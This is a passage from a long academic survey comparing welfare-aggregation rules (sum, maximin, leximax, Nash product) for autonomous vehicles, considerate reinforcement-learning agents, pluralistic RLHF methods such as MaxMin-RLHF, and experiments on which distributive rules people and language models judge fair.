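Leben's rule takes probability into account, unlike Geisslinger and colleagues' term for the greatest harm. In the earlier example, suppose the harm figures are the chances of dying in a collision. The pedestrian on the first path has a 99.9% chance of survival, and the passenger on the second has a 55% chance. A car following Leben's rule would take the first path, while a car that minimised only the greatest possible harm would take the second. Two engineers could therefore both say their cars follow Rawls, even though the cars would choose different paths.

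*Against Leben's Rawlsian Collision Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Keeling, 2017) argues that we have reason to reject Leben's answer. One doubt about Leben's use of Rawls is that survival is plausibly a primary good, but a probability of survival isn't obviously one. The people behind Leben's veil are therefore choosing between gambles over a primary good rather than between shares of it.

Keeling's argument also relies on a standard condition for rational choice under risk. If A is better than B and B is better than C, then A with a small enough chance of getting C instead should still be better than B. Someone who follows maximin violates this condition, like Harsanyi's New Yorker, who turns down an excellent job because the flight might crash.

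The condition counts especially against Leben's rule because the rule treats two kinds of uncertainty differently. Suppose a car has to choose between two actions that affect 100 people. Under the first, 99 people have a 99% chance of survival and one has a 49% chance. Under the second, everyone has a 50% chance. A car following Leben's rule takes the second action, which raises one person's chance by one percentage point but raises expected deaths from 1.5 to 50. Someone equally likely to be any of the 100 people would have a 98.5% chance of surviving under the first action and a 50% chance under the second.

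Behind the veil, Leben's chooser lets a small chance of being the unlucky person outweigh everything else. But she judges that person's position by its probability of survival. A defender would need to explain why she should weigh outcomes by their probability when she is uncertain whether she will die, but not when she is uncertain which person she is.

Leben could reply, as Rawls does, that nobody should have to accept a worse position merely because it benefits others. But Scanlon's original test favours the first action without adding up any deaths, because the person most at risk loses only one percentage point under that action, while each of the others loses 49 under the second. Leben's rule is easier to defend when the actions differ greatly for the person most at risk and only slightly for everyone else, but in those cases minimising expected deaths will often select the same action.

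## Agents that serve or affect many people

Leben's car starts with an estimate of everyone's chance of survival, but an agent that learns by trial and error often starts with only a reward for its own task. Costs to other people then have no effect on its choices unless its designers include them.

### What an agent leaves for others

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, proposed adding a score for the state in which an agent leaves the world. In their main set-up, the agent finishes its task before anyone else acts. A value function V gives the future reward that somebody can expect from a given state, and the agent has a list of possible value functions with a probability for each. If s₀ is the starting state and s is the state in which the agent stops, the score can take three forms:

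| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Expected | Average of V(s), weighted by probability |
| Worst-case | Smallest V(s) on the list |
| Capped | Average of min(V(s), V(s₀)), weighted by probability |

The designers multiply the agent's own reward by one "caring coefficient", α₁, and this score by another, α₂. If α₂ is zero, the agent ignores everyone else.

If each value function belongs to a different person and all are equally probable, the expected score follows the sum rule and the worst-case score follows the max rule. But the value functions may instead be guesses about what one person wants, in which case using the worst-case score is a form of robust planning.

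Suppose person 1 works at one end of a corridor that takes ten minutes to walk, and persons 2 and 3 work at the other end. A robot has borrowed a trolley that was two minutes' walk from person 1, and all three people will need it later. If value is minus walking time, the cap means that nobody's walk counts as shorter than it was at the start.

| Where the robot leaves the trolley | Walks (minutes) | Total | Longest | Total with the cap |
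|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where it was | 2, 8, 8 | 18 | 8 | 18 |
| In the middle | 5, 5, 5 | 15 | 5 | 21 |
| Near persons 2 and 3 | 9, 1, 1 | 11 | 9 | 25 |

If we ignore the robot's own effort, the far end has the best expected score, the middle has the best worst-case score, and putting the trolley back has the best capped score.

Moving the trolley to the far end adds seven minutes for person 1 and saves the other two people fourteen. If the designers capped only the total, any total below 18 would count as 18. All three places would then tie, and the others' gains would offset person 1's loss. With a separate cap for each person, the gains don't lower the score and the seven-minute loss counts in full, so the score is 25 rather than 18.

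The capped score treats the starting position as an entitlement. Person 1 keeps her short walk only because the trolley happened to be near her. The score also violates anonymity, since walks of (1, 1, 9) have a capped total of 19 while walks of (9, 1, 1) have a capped total of 25. It violates strong Pareto because shortening a walk below its starting length does not change the score. Because the score still sums losses, the agent would make one person lose seven minutes to save eight others from losing one minute each.

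Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also suggest a version that multiplies each person's expected value by a separate caring coefficient and then takes the smallest result. This works as intended when values are negative but has the opposite effect when they are positive. If two people's values are 5 and 6, raising the first person's coefficient from 1 to 2 changes the results to 10 and 6, so the agent now attends to the second person instead of the first.

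Another difficulty is that the agent receives the score only when it stops, so it may avoid a bad score by never stopping. The team proves that this can't happen with the expected score if every step has a negative reward, future rewards count in full, and some policy is sure to reach the end.

### The key, the garden and the doll

The team tested these ideas in gridworlds. In one of them, two agents each have to make a box in a factory that has only one key. When both agents act at the same time and the second follows a fixed routine, the first agent's best behaviour depends on α₂ as follows:

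| Weight on the second agent | First agent's behaviour | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/90 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 |
| Between 1/90 and 1 | Returns the key | −25 | −33 |
| Above 1 | Lets the second agent go first | −33 | −25 |

Returning the key lowers the first agent's reward by 1 and raises the second's by 90, so it is worthwhile even if the first agent gives the second's reward only a tiny weight. Going second lowers the first agent's reward by 8 and raises the other's by 8, so it is worthwhile only if the first agent gives the other's reward more weight than its own.

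When the agents act one after the other, a large weight makes the first agent carry extra materials to the factory for the second. The second agent could have carried them itself at the same cost or less, so the combined reward is highest at a moderate weight.

A large weight can also harm third parties. In another gridworld, the shortest path crosses agent 2's garden, and walking through it reduces agent 2's reward by 20. With no weight on agent 2, the acting agent walks through the garden, and with a weight of 1 it goes around it. With a weight of 10, it gives up 50 in reward to build a fence, which forces agent 3 to take the longer path too.

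A third example has the same pattern as the trolley example. Several agents want to play with a doll, and the acting agent chooses where to leave it. Under the expected score, the acting agent leaves the doll close to most of them. Under the worst-case score, it leaves the doll where the farthest agent's walk is as short as possible, and under the capped score, it leaves the doll where it was.

These experiments illustrate what the formulas do when the agent already has suitable information about the others. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues leave open how to obtain realistic value functions and how to put different people's rewards on one scale.

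### One reward model for people who disagree

Developers of language models often learn the reward from people's choices. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose between pairs of answers, and developers train a reward model to predict those choices. They then train the language model to earn high predicted rewards, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

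The usual reward model assumes that the probability of preferring one answer to another depends on the gap between their rewards. A gap of 0 means a 50% chance, and a gap of 1 means about 73%. If people disagree, a single model fits the average of their choices, which can differ from the average of their benefits.

Suppose 70% of people prefer answer A by a gap of 1, and 30% prefer answer B by a gap of 5. The first group chooses A 73% of the time and the second less than 1% of the time, so A wins about 51% of all comparisons and gets the higher reward. But if the gaps are comparable between people, the average gap in favor of A is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 5 = −0.8, so the sum rule selects B. Training on pooled choices can therefore depart from both the sum rule and the max rule.

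How much benefit this can lose depends on how consistently people choose. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, build on a result by Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang about distortion, the best achievable average benefit divided by the average benefit that training achieves. If benefits lie between 0 and 1 and each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

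(β/2) × (e^β + 1)/(e^β − 1)

in every case, where a larger β means that people choose their preferred answer more reliably. At β = 4, this is about 2.07, so people may get less than half of the achievable benefit. The figure rises with β because someone who always picks their favourite gives no sign of how strongly they prefer it.

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, proved a related result about groups. They define a group's alignment gap as the difference between how well a model trained for that group alone would serve it and how well the shared model does. For a group with distinctive preferences, the gap under a single reward model is at least

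K × ε × (1 − η).

Here η is the group's share of the feedback, and K is a positive constant that depends on the training set-up. With two groups, ε is the distance between their preferences. With more groups, ε measures how much further this group is from a chosen comparison group than any other group is. If ε and K are the same, a group that supplies 10% of the feedback has a minimum gap 4.5 times that of a group that supplies 80%.

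The team calls this an impossibility result, but the result alone doesn't favour the max rule. If one group wants long answers and another wants short ones, any shared model will disappoint at least one of them. Changing the training rule can only change which group has the larger gap.

### Training for the worst-off group

Chakraborty and colleagues' alternative uses a separate reward model for each group. If the groups are unknown, an algorithm assigns each person to the reward model that best predicts their choices, retrains each model on the people assigned to it, and repeats. Developers then look for the language model π that maximises

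(lowest average reward of any group under π) − β × (drift of π from the original model).

Each training step updates the language model for the group with the lowest reward. The parameter β sets the size of the drift penalty.

The first test of the method used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write film reviews. In the simulated feedback, 80% of people wanted positive reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Training with a single reward produced positive but long reviews, while max-min training produced short, positive ones.

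They then used a larger model, Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 simulating three pairs of groups. When the larger group in one pair had ten times as many people, a single reward model predicted its choices 71.6% of the time but the smaller group's only 42% of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin. Averaged over the three pairs, the trained models beat the original model in these percentages of comparisons:

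| Training | Larger group | Smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward, equal groups | 55.2 | 52.9 |
| Single reward, 2 to 1 | 56.3 | 48.2 |
| Single reward, 10 to 1 | 55.0 | 45.4 |
| Max-min | 56.6 | 57.2 |

Max-min training did best for both groups, so the smaller group didn't gain at the larger group's expense. But the max-min method appears to have learned its rewards from equal numbers of people in each group, so the first row is the fairest comparison. Unlike the other methods, it also used separate reward models and maximised the lowest reward. The experiment can't show which of these differences helped, because the team didn't test separate reward models with averaged rewards.

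### Average and max-min training in later tests

*MPO* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2025) avoids further reinforcement learning by combining models already trained for separate aims. It raises each model's probability for an answer to a power, multiplies the results, and rescales the products so that they add up to 1 across all possible answers. The powers also add up to 1, and an algorithm chooses them to solve a version of the max-min problem.

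This kind of mixing favours compromise. Suppose one model gives three answers probabilities of 60%, 4% and 36%, and another gives them 4%, 60% and 36%. With equal powers of 1/2, the mixture gives the third answer about 54%, although each model gives it only 36%. Picking one of the two models at random would leave it at 36%.

Wang and colleagues trained models to be helpful, harmless and humorous, and measured how often each beat the original model on each quality. With a weak drift penalty, the lowest of the three win rates was 44.8% for an equal-weight blend of the separate models, 44.6% for MaxMin-RLHF and 46.3% for MPO. With a stronger penalty, the figures were 50.0%, 46.1% and 53.1%. MaxMin-RLHF had a lower minimum than simple blending both times, although it was designed to raise the minimum. The test compared qualities of an answer rather than groups of people, so it provides little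 evidence about majorities and minorities.

Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026), in *APPA*, compared the rules across groups of survey respondents. They trained small models to predict how groups would answer opinion questions, either by estimating the share of a group that would choose each option or by ranking the options. They compared averaging the groups' rewards, using only the lowest reward, and their own method, APPA, which gives more weight to groups that the model has served badly so far. If one group's past score is 0.1 lower than another's, APPA gives it about 2.7 times the weight. These are the scores for Llama-3.2-3B, with the average over groups first and the worst group's score second:

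| Task | Average reward | Lowest reward | APPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries, shares | 0.826, 0.802 | 0.826, 0.801 | 0.848, 0.834 |
| Countries, ranking | 0.526, 0.417 | 0.451, 0.431 | 0.536, 0.487 |
| US groups, shares | 0.859, 0.824 | 0.856, 0.811 | 0.872, 0.841 |
| US groups, ranking | 0.475, 0.270 | 0.434, 0.294 | 0.499, 0.285 |

In the ranking tasks, training on the lowest reward helped the worst-off group slightly but lowered the average considerably. In the other two tasks, it improved neither. One likely reason is that it discards feedback from every other group, even where the groups agree. APPA usually did better on both measures, which suggests that some of the apparent conflict between helping the worst-off group and raising the average came from inefficient training. However, the scores compare the models with another model's predictions of what each group would say, not with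 people's reactions.

Small minorities are a further problem for max-min training because they supply less feedback from which to learn what they want. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) found in *SharedRep-RLHF* that a minority had to supply about 20% of the feedback before MaxMin-RLHF served it roughly as well as the majority. They propose learning features that all groups share from everyone's feedback, and learning how much each feature matters to a group from that group's feedback alone.

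In a film-review test, MaxMin-RLHF scored 0.590 for a minority that supplied 1% of the feedback, and the new method scored 0.687. Max-min training with the minority's true rewards would have scored 0.808. On school mathematics problems, the new method helped minorities of 10% or less, but MaxMin-RLHF did better for minorities of 15% and 20%. Pooling information seems most useful when a group has given very little feedback.

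Developers can also collect more feedback from people whose preferences they predict badly. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) considers a budget that pays for human answers to 20% of comparisons, while an AI model predicts the rest. It gives each person a score for the accuracy of their labels and combines the scores with a formula like the power sums. In one setting, improving the labels of someone with a score of 0.5 counts about 7.5 times as much as the same improvement for someone with a score of 0.9.

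They prove that maximising the average score can leave one group below its required minimum even when the budget could meet every group's minimum. In their tests with simulated people, a version that also favoured a chosen group recovered 75–86% of the average accuracy lost by training only on the AI model's guesses.

### Who defines the groups

Max-min training protects only the groups that someone has defined. Chakraborty and colleagues' algorithm finds the groups' members, but the developers choose how many groups there are. If they choose two and a small third group exists, the algorithm has to place that group's members in one of the other two, and the lowest reward may not reflect what those people want. Srewa and colleagues instead use countries and demographic categories. Each group counts equally whatever its population, so even their average isn't a sum over people, and a group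 can score well while some of its members are badly served.

*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) uses two measures to judge a division of people into groups. Representativeness is higher when each group's shared values match its members' own choices. Conciseness is the amount of disagreement between the two most similar groups. Putting everyone in a group of their own allows the best match, but if two people want nearly the same things, conciseness is close to zero. Balancing the two measures helps describe a society, but it doesn't determine which groups deserve protection.

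Brodkey and colleagues' method learns a separate policy for each group, which can remove the conflict altogether. They give an example with two answers and two equally common types of user, where each type gets a benefit of 1 from a different answer and 0 from the other. Giving everyone the same answer yields an average benefit of one half, while giving each type its preferred answer raises the average to 1. This works for private conversations, but a delivery robot can't take a different route for each person in the building.

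Brodkey and colleagues' method also allows groups to overlap, so someone can belong to both a regional group and an age group. Developers have to list the groups in advance. Adding groups requires only a little more feedback, but the guarantee is weaker for groups with fewer members in the data.

### A group that cannot be satisfied

The max rule compares reward levels between groups to find the lowest, which requires a common zero. People's choices between answers don't provide one, because they reveal only differences within each group. If developers add 100 to all of one group's rewards, the gaps between answers and the predicted choices stay the same, but that group will probably never have the lowest reward again.

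Mukherjee and colleagues identify the worst-off group as the one whose ideal model gives the most varied answers. This result can't hold for every set of rewards, because adding a constant to a group's rewards can change whether it is worst-off without changing its ideal model.

Wang and colleagues adjust each group's rewards before comparing them. An answer's adjusted reward depends on how much more likely a model trained for the group is to give that answer than the original model is. This removes any constant added to a group's rewards. But it also makes the original model the common starting point, and that model may already suit some groups much better than others.

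Even with a suitable scale, one group may do badly under every possible answer. Wang and colleagues warn that without adjustment, a reward that is always the lowest will largely determine the result. Suppose the first group can get a benefit of at most 0.30. Answer A gives the first group 0.30 and the second 0.40, while answer B gives them 0.29 and 0.90. Max-min training favors A, which gives the first group 0.01 more than B but the second group 0.50 less.

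Brodkey and colleagues would judge each group against its own best achievable result. Answer A gives the first group its best result, but the second group's best is 2.25 times what it receives. Answer B gives the second group its best result, and the first group's best is only 1.03 times what it receives. B is therefore much better by this measure. When Brodkey and colleagues tested their method on people's ratings of four coffees, the worst group's distortion averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for a method that ignored groups.

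Comparing each group's result with the best answer available to it stops a group from controlling the outcome just because none of the answers suits it, much as the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule does for households that share a power grid. But it also counts a group as well served when every available answer is bad for it. If the answers are poor because developers never considered that group, the comparison hides the problem.

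### When people hold different beliefs

People who share an agent may disagree about facts as well as about what they want. Harsanyi's theorem supports a sum with fixed weights when everyone assigns the same probabilities to outcomes. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) shows that fixed weights are not enough when people's probabilities differ.

In their example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. A whole cake is worth 30 to either of them, half is worth 20, and none is worth 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. Neither cares about the colour. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this arrangement in advance.

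A robot that maximises a sum with fixed weights can't do as well for both. Let *r* be the weight on Alice's benefit and 1 − *r* the weight on Bob's. Giving Alice the cake scores 30*r*, splitting it scores 20, and giving it to Bob scores 30(1 − *r*). Whatever the cake's colour, the robot gives it to Bob if *r* is below one third, splits it if *r* is between one third and two thirds, and gives it to Alice if *r* is above two thirds. At exactly one third or two thirds, two options tie and the robot could use the colour to choose between them, but one of the two people could still expect at most 20.

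The solution is to choose the whole policy before anyone sees the cake. Each policy that is Pareto-optimal, or not wasteful, maximises a weighted sum of what Alice expects by her own beliefs and what Bob expects by his. Each person's expectation is itself a sum over colours, so the robot can maximise the part for each colour separately. For a red cake, that part is

w₁ × 0.9 × (Alice's benefit) + w₂ × 0.1 × (Bob's benefit).

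If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake turns out to be red, Alice's benefit counts nine times as much as Bob's, so the agent gives her the whole cake. If the cake is green, the weights are reversed, so Bob gets it all. In general, the agent multiplies each person's starting weight by the probability that person assigned to what the agent has since observed. It judges future outcomes for each person using that person's own updated beliefs. If both people had assigned the same probabilities, the ratio between their weights would never change, which is Harsanyi's case.

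If Alice gave each of three independent observations a 90% chance and Bob gave each 10%, her weight relative to his grows by a factor of 729 after all three occur. Someone with little access to good information could therefore lose almost all influence over a shared agent, even though their needs have not changed.

We can also doubt that the bet is better for Alice and Bob together, because it always produces a total benefit of 30, while splitting the cake produces 40. Each expects 27 from the bet and favours it only because each expects to win. A planner who used any single probability for the colour would expect a higher total from splitting. Critch and Russell's result therefore depends on accepting the Pareto condition even when people agree for incompatible reasons.

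Under the max rule, the bet is better ex ante because it raises the lower expectation from 20 to 27, but splitting the cake is better ex post because the bet leaves one of them with nothing.

Critch and Russell assume that Alice and Bob know each other's beliefs and still disagree, and that they choose the robot's policy in advance. They also note that such an agreement works only if both sides honour it after the bet is settled. Bob would gain by changing the robot's instructions once a red cake arrives.

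## Which rule people judge fair

Like Alice and Bob's agreement, any rule for combining costs lasts only while the people it affects accept it. Most studies of which rules people choose use benefits instead of costs, so the max rule appears here as maximin, which makes the smallest benefit as large as possible.

### Choosing incomes behind a veil

Rawls and Harsanyi disagreed about what people would choose if they did not know their own position. Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992), in *Choosing Justice*, put the question to students at four universities in Canada, the United States and Poland. In groups of five, the students considered four principles for distributing income:

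- maximise the lowest income
- maximise the average income
- maximise the average, provided that nobody falls below a floor set by the group
- maximise the average, provided that the gap between the highest and lowest incomes stays within a limit set by the group

Each student first passed a test on the principles and practised using them, drawing an income class from a bag and earning $1 for every $10,000 of income. The group then discussed which principle to adopt. If all the members agreed on one, the experimenters used it to select an income distribution and gave each member a random place in it.

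Of the 81 groups that chose a principle, one chose to maximise the lowest income and ten chose to maximise the average. About 78% chose the average with a floor. Almost nobody wanted to maximise the lowest income, even though Frohlich and Oppenheimer had tried to draw attention to the worst outcome in some sessions. They did this either by lowering the lowest incomes in the practice problems or by giving students $40 and asking them to distribute losses from it.

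How far a floor departs from the sum rule depends on its height. One sample problem had these four distributions, with averages that assume equally large income classes:

| Distribution | Lowest income | Average income |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $12,000 | $21,600 |
| 2 | $13,000 | $20,000 |
| 3 | $14,000 | $21,200 |
| 4 | $15,000 | $18,200 |

A floor of $12,000 or less leads to distribution 1, as the sum rule does. A floor of $13,000 leads to distribution 3, and a floor of $15,000 leads to distribution 4, as maximin does. At the three North American universities, the average floor was between about $10,300 and $11,300, which would have led to the same distribution as the sum rule in this problem. A floor in that range would have changed the choice in a harsher problem, where the lowest class got $6,000 under the distribution with the highest average, $12,000 with the floor, and $13,000 under maximin.

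The popular principle therefore resembles the ceiling on risk in Geisslinger and colleagues' driving planner. It protects people from very bad outcomes but gives the worst-off no extra weight once everyone is above the floor.

The students' choices may reflect caution about their own pay as well as concern for others. One hoped to be rich but did not want "the feeling that there are people hungry", while another liked knowing that nobody would leave with nothing. An earlier report on the experiments, *Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice* (1987), gives some evidence that caution was not the main explanation. A cautious person has more reason to support maximising the lowest income, but students who were more willing to take risks supported it slightly more.

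### Choosing whom an AI assistant should help

More recent experiments seem to point the other way. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues recruited 2,508 people online for the five studies in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (2023). Participants believed they were harvesting trees alongside three other people, but in most of the studies the others were bots. Some fields had many more trees than others, and a larger harvest earned a larger bonus.

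Each participant chose a principle for an AI assistant that would add to the group's harvest. The assistant could either collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping people with dense fields, or collect trees for the most disadvantaged. Some participants chose before they learned which field was theirs, and others chose afterwards.

Most participants who did not know their field told the assistant to help the disadvantaged. In the first study, their odds of doing so were 9.3 times those of participants who knew their field, with a plausible range of 2.7 to 37.6. In the next three studies, their odds were 2.2 to 4.5 times as high.

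These results are compatible with Frohlich and Oppenheimer's. Weidinger and colleagues offered only two principles, so participants who wanted to guarantee a minimum and then maximize the total could not choose that combination. In the video game version, the assistant also mainly helped the two poorer positions, not just the poorest. Choosing that assistant shows that people want to give the worse-off some priority, but not that they would do so however much everyone else lost.

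Weidinger and colleagues argue that fairness drove these choices more than caution did. In the first study, whether participants mentioned fairness when explaining their choices accounted for about 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, while attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5%. But someone who has just chosen to help the disadvantaged will naturally call that choice fair, so mentioning fairness may partly be a description of the choice rather than the reason for it.

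The experimenters then gave participants a new position and asked them to choose again. In the second study, some people who had chosen to help the disadvantaged would now have gained by switching to the largest total. Of these, 66% of those who had first chosen behind the veil kept their principle, compared with 30% of those who had known their position. Only 29% of people who had chosen the largest total behind the veil kept it when they would have gained by switching. This suggests that people who choose behind the veil are more likely to keep priority for the worse-off than the largest total once they know their position, although the second choice was hypothetical.

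The veil had no statistically significant effect when the experimenters replaced the descriptions with "Principle A" and "Principle B" and showed only bar charts. Weidinger and colleagues suggest that people need words to reason about morality. Alternatively, the phrase "most disadvantaged" may have steered people towards helping.

### Compromises between groups

Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, removed self-interest in a different way, by asking American adults to judge proposals that affected other people. In each scenario, participants picked the "best compromise" from three proposals by a local health department that affected three equally large groups. For instance, one proposal saves the groups $1, $101 and $101 per medical visit, and another saves each group $51. The first has the larger total ($203 against $153), but the second has the larger Nash product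 (51 × 51 × 51 = 132,651 against 1 × 101 × 101 = 10,201).

The main experiment had 102 participants in each of four conditions, three of which included charts. When the two rules disagreed, participants chose as follows:

| Condition | Nash product's choice | Sum rule's choice |
|---|---|---|
| No charts | 54% | 17% |
| With charts | 67–76% | 11–18% |

Random guessing would have given each proposal 33%, so this is strong evidence that people do not judge compromises by the total alone. It is weaker evidence that they use the product, because every benefit in these scenarios was 1, 51 or 101, and with only those numbers the product ranks all possible proposals exactly as leximin does. Participants who put the worst-off group first would therefore have given the same answers.

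The product and minimum rules disagree when the choice is between benefits of (40, 40, 40), which have the higher minimum, and (35, 100, 100), which have a much larger product. Moore and colleagues report that when the two rules disagreed, participants strongly preferred the option with the larger product. They also mention an experiment by Bruner in which people favoured the largest total over the largest minimum, so the evidence against absolute priority for the worst-off comes from more than one team.

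The word "compromise" may have favoured proposals that leave no group with almost nothing. Someone could think one proposal is the best compromise and still believe another does more good. Also, the sum and the product picked different proposals in only about 17% of scenarios with random benefits, and in only 0.7% of cases that the team took from Moral Machine, a large survey about car crashes.

### Driving dilemmas

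Geisslinger and colleagues cite a virtual-reality study as evidence that most people support minimising total harm. In that study, *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism* (Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues, 2017), 189 people drove a virtual car towards one person in one lane and a group in the other. Only 7 hit the group when the choice was one against two or one against six, and 12 did when it was one against four.

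This result counts against Taurek's view that a rescuer may ignore how many people are in each group. It does not support the sum rule over leximax, because leximax also spares the larger group when everyone would suffer roughly the same harm.

Majorities do not always favor sparing the larger group, either. *Decision Making in Driving Moral Dilemmas* describes two other simulator studies in which only 43% and 44% of participants spared it. In one, participants had about two seconds to decide and most did nothing, so the result may reflect how quickly people can react more than what they think is right.

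To test whether people follow the sum rule or the max rule, an experimenter has to vary how much each person stands to lose. Suppose a car must either expose each of five pedestrians to a 10% chance of serious injury or expose its driver to a 40% chance. Under the sum rule, the car should endanger the driver, because 0.4 expected injuries are fewer than 0.5. Under the max rule, it should endanger the pedestrians, because then nobody faces more than a 10% risk. In *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles*, de Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2021) varied the risk of injury in four experiments. Most participants programmed the car to save five pedestrians rather than the driver, but the perceived risk affected their choices. The researchers call saving the five "utilitarian", although it minimises expected harm only if the five face more total risk than the driver.

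Knowing one's own position matters here too. According to *Moral Judgements on the Actions of Self-Driving Cars and Human Drivers*, people in an earlier study approved of cars that endanger fewer lives, even if that puts the occupants at risk, but preferred to buy cars that protect the occupants. Faulhaber and colleagues' participants seemed more selfless when they could spare a group by driving off a cliff. Their choices best fitted a model in which people sacrifice themselves when the group has at least five members. But nobody was in real danger, and some participants thought the car was too slow to kill anyone.

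The experiments therefore differ in what they can show:

| Experiment | At stake | Own position | What it compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frohlich and Oppenheimer | Small payments to participants | Hidden | Sum, maximin and mixed rules |
| Weidinger and colleagues | A bonus of up to £1.50 | Hidden or known | Largest total and help for the worse-off |
| Moore and colleagues | Imagined health benefits | Outside the groups | Sum and Nash product |
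| Faulhaber and colleagues | Virtual lives | Known | Larger and smaller numbers of equal harms |
| de Melo and colleagues | Imagined injuries | Known | Five pedestrians and one driver, at varying risk |

None of them compares a large cost to one person with tiny costs to an enormous number of people, the case where the sum rule and leximax differ most.

### What language models choose

Moore and colleagues gave the same scenarios to GPT-4, a language model from 2023. When the sum and the product recommended different proposals, GPT-4 favoured the product even more than people did. When both rules recommended the same proposal, people who had charts usually picked it. But in the main set of scenarios, GPT-4 picked it more often than chance only when the prompt explained how to calculate the product. Its apparent agreement with people in the first case is therefore a poor reason to trust it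 to find compromises.

Researchers have mostly tested newer models on different questions. In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, Hosseini and Khanna (2025) asked four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to divide goods fairly. In one of their examples, the division with the largest total gives two people benefits of 80 and 40, maximin gives them 45 and 65, and an equal division gives them 35 each and leaves one item unused.

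People often chose to minimise inequality in such problems, but the models rarely did. The models more often proposed envy-free divisions, in which nobody prefers another person's share, and used maximin mainly to choose between these. But when Hosseini and Khanna listed the possible divisions and asked for the fairest, GPT-4o and Claude consistently picked equal ones. The difference between people and models may therefore come from the difficulty of constructing an equal division, as well as from what the models favour.

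*Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models as allocators and found that many leaned strongly towards efficiency at the expense of fairness. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) reports that models more readily endorse harming one person to save several after discussing a dilemma in groups. As in the driving study, that choice may be consistent with both the sum and leximax.

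*Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared seven language models with 150 people on identical questions about sharing a pirates' treasure. The models gave the same answer as the matching person 55–67% of the time. GPT-5.6-Terra, the newest model, agreed 61% of the time, less than the much smaller Phi-4. The questions were about whether people would accept their own share or swap it, so they tested envy and proportional shares, not whether people prefer the best total or the best outcome for the worst-off person.

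A language model's answers to such questions may not predict how it acts as an agent. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) measured language models' preferences with standard tests, then had them play games in which their own gains could conflict with other players' gains, equality and the environment. The test results did not consistently predict their play, but behavioural models fitted to one game helped predict choices in the others. To learn how a language model will combine people's costs, a planner should therefore observe how it allocates them.

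### Whether popular judgments show what is fair

A rule that most people favour may still be unfair. In Faulhaber and colleagues' crash dilemmas, for example, participants usually spared younger people, which violates anonymity. *How does the method change what we measure?*, which compares virtual reality with text surveys, notes that a German government commission ruled out considering individual characteristics in such crashes. It also argues that dilemma studies can show where intuitions conflict with moral theories and regulations, but not how cars should behave.

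Frohlich and Oppenheimer agree that a near consensus has no ethical standing by itself, but they claim that it gains standing if people reason impartially. They looked for signs that the students' backgrounds had decided the result. Under the same basic design, 9 of 12 Polish groups and all 14 North American groups chose a floor, despite large differences in the students' attitudes and circumstances. This similarity makes it less likely that local conditions alone explain the result. It does not show that the veil is the right test of fairness, and someone who thinks that Rawls or Harsanyi set up the veil wrongly has no reason to defer to choices made behind it.

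Weidinger and colleagues accept that their evidence cannot settle what is fair. They justify using it by arguing that AI developers should not impose their own values on everyone else, and that choices carry more authority if people still endorse them after learning their position. DeepMind (2020) made a similar argument for principles that already have wide support, such as human rights. Frohlich and Oppenheimer add the practical reason that people may resist a rule or work less under it if they come to resent what it takes from them.

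These are good reasons to seek people's acceptance, but they support a rule's legitimacy more directly than its fairness. They also don't settle whose acceptance counts. Four of the delivery robot's five people would accept plan A if they knew that person 1 would be the one to wait. Before anyone knows who will be delayed, the planner could instead ask all five to agree on the longest delay that the robot may impose on anyone. Their agreement would not prove that the limit was right, but person 1 would have helped to set it.
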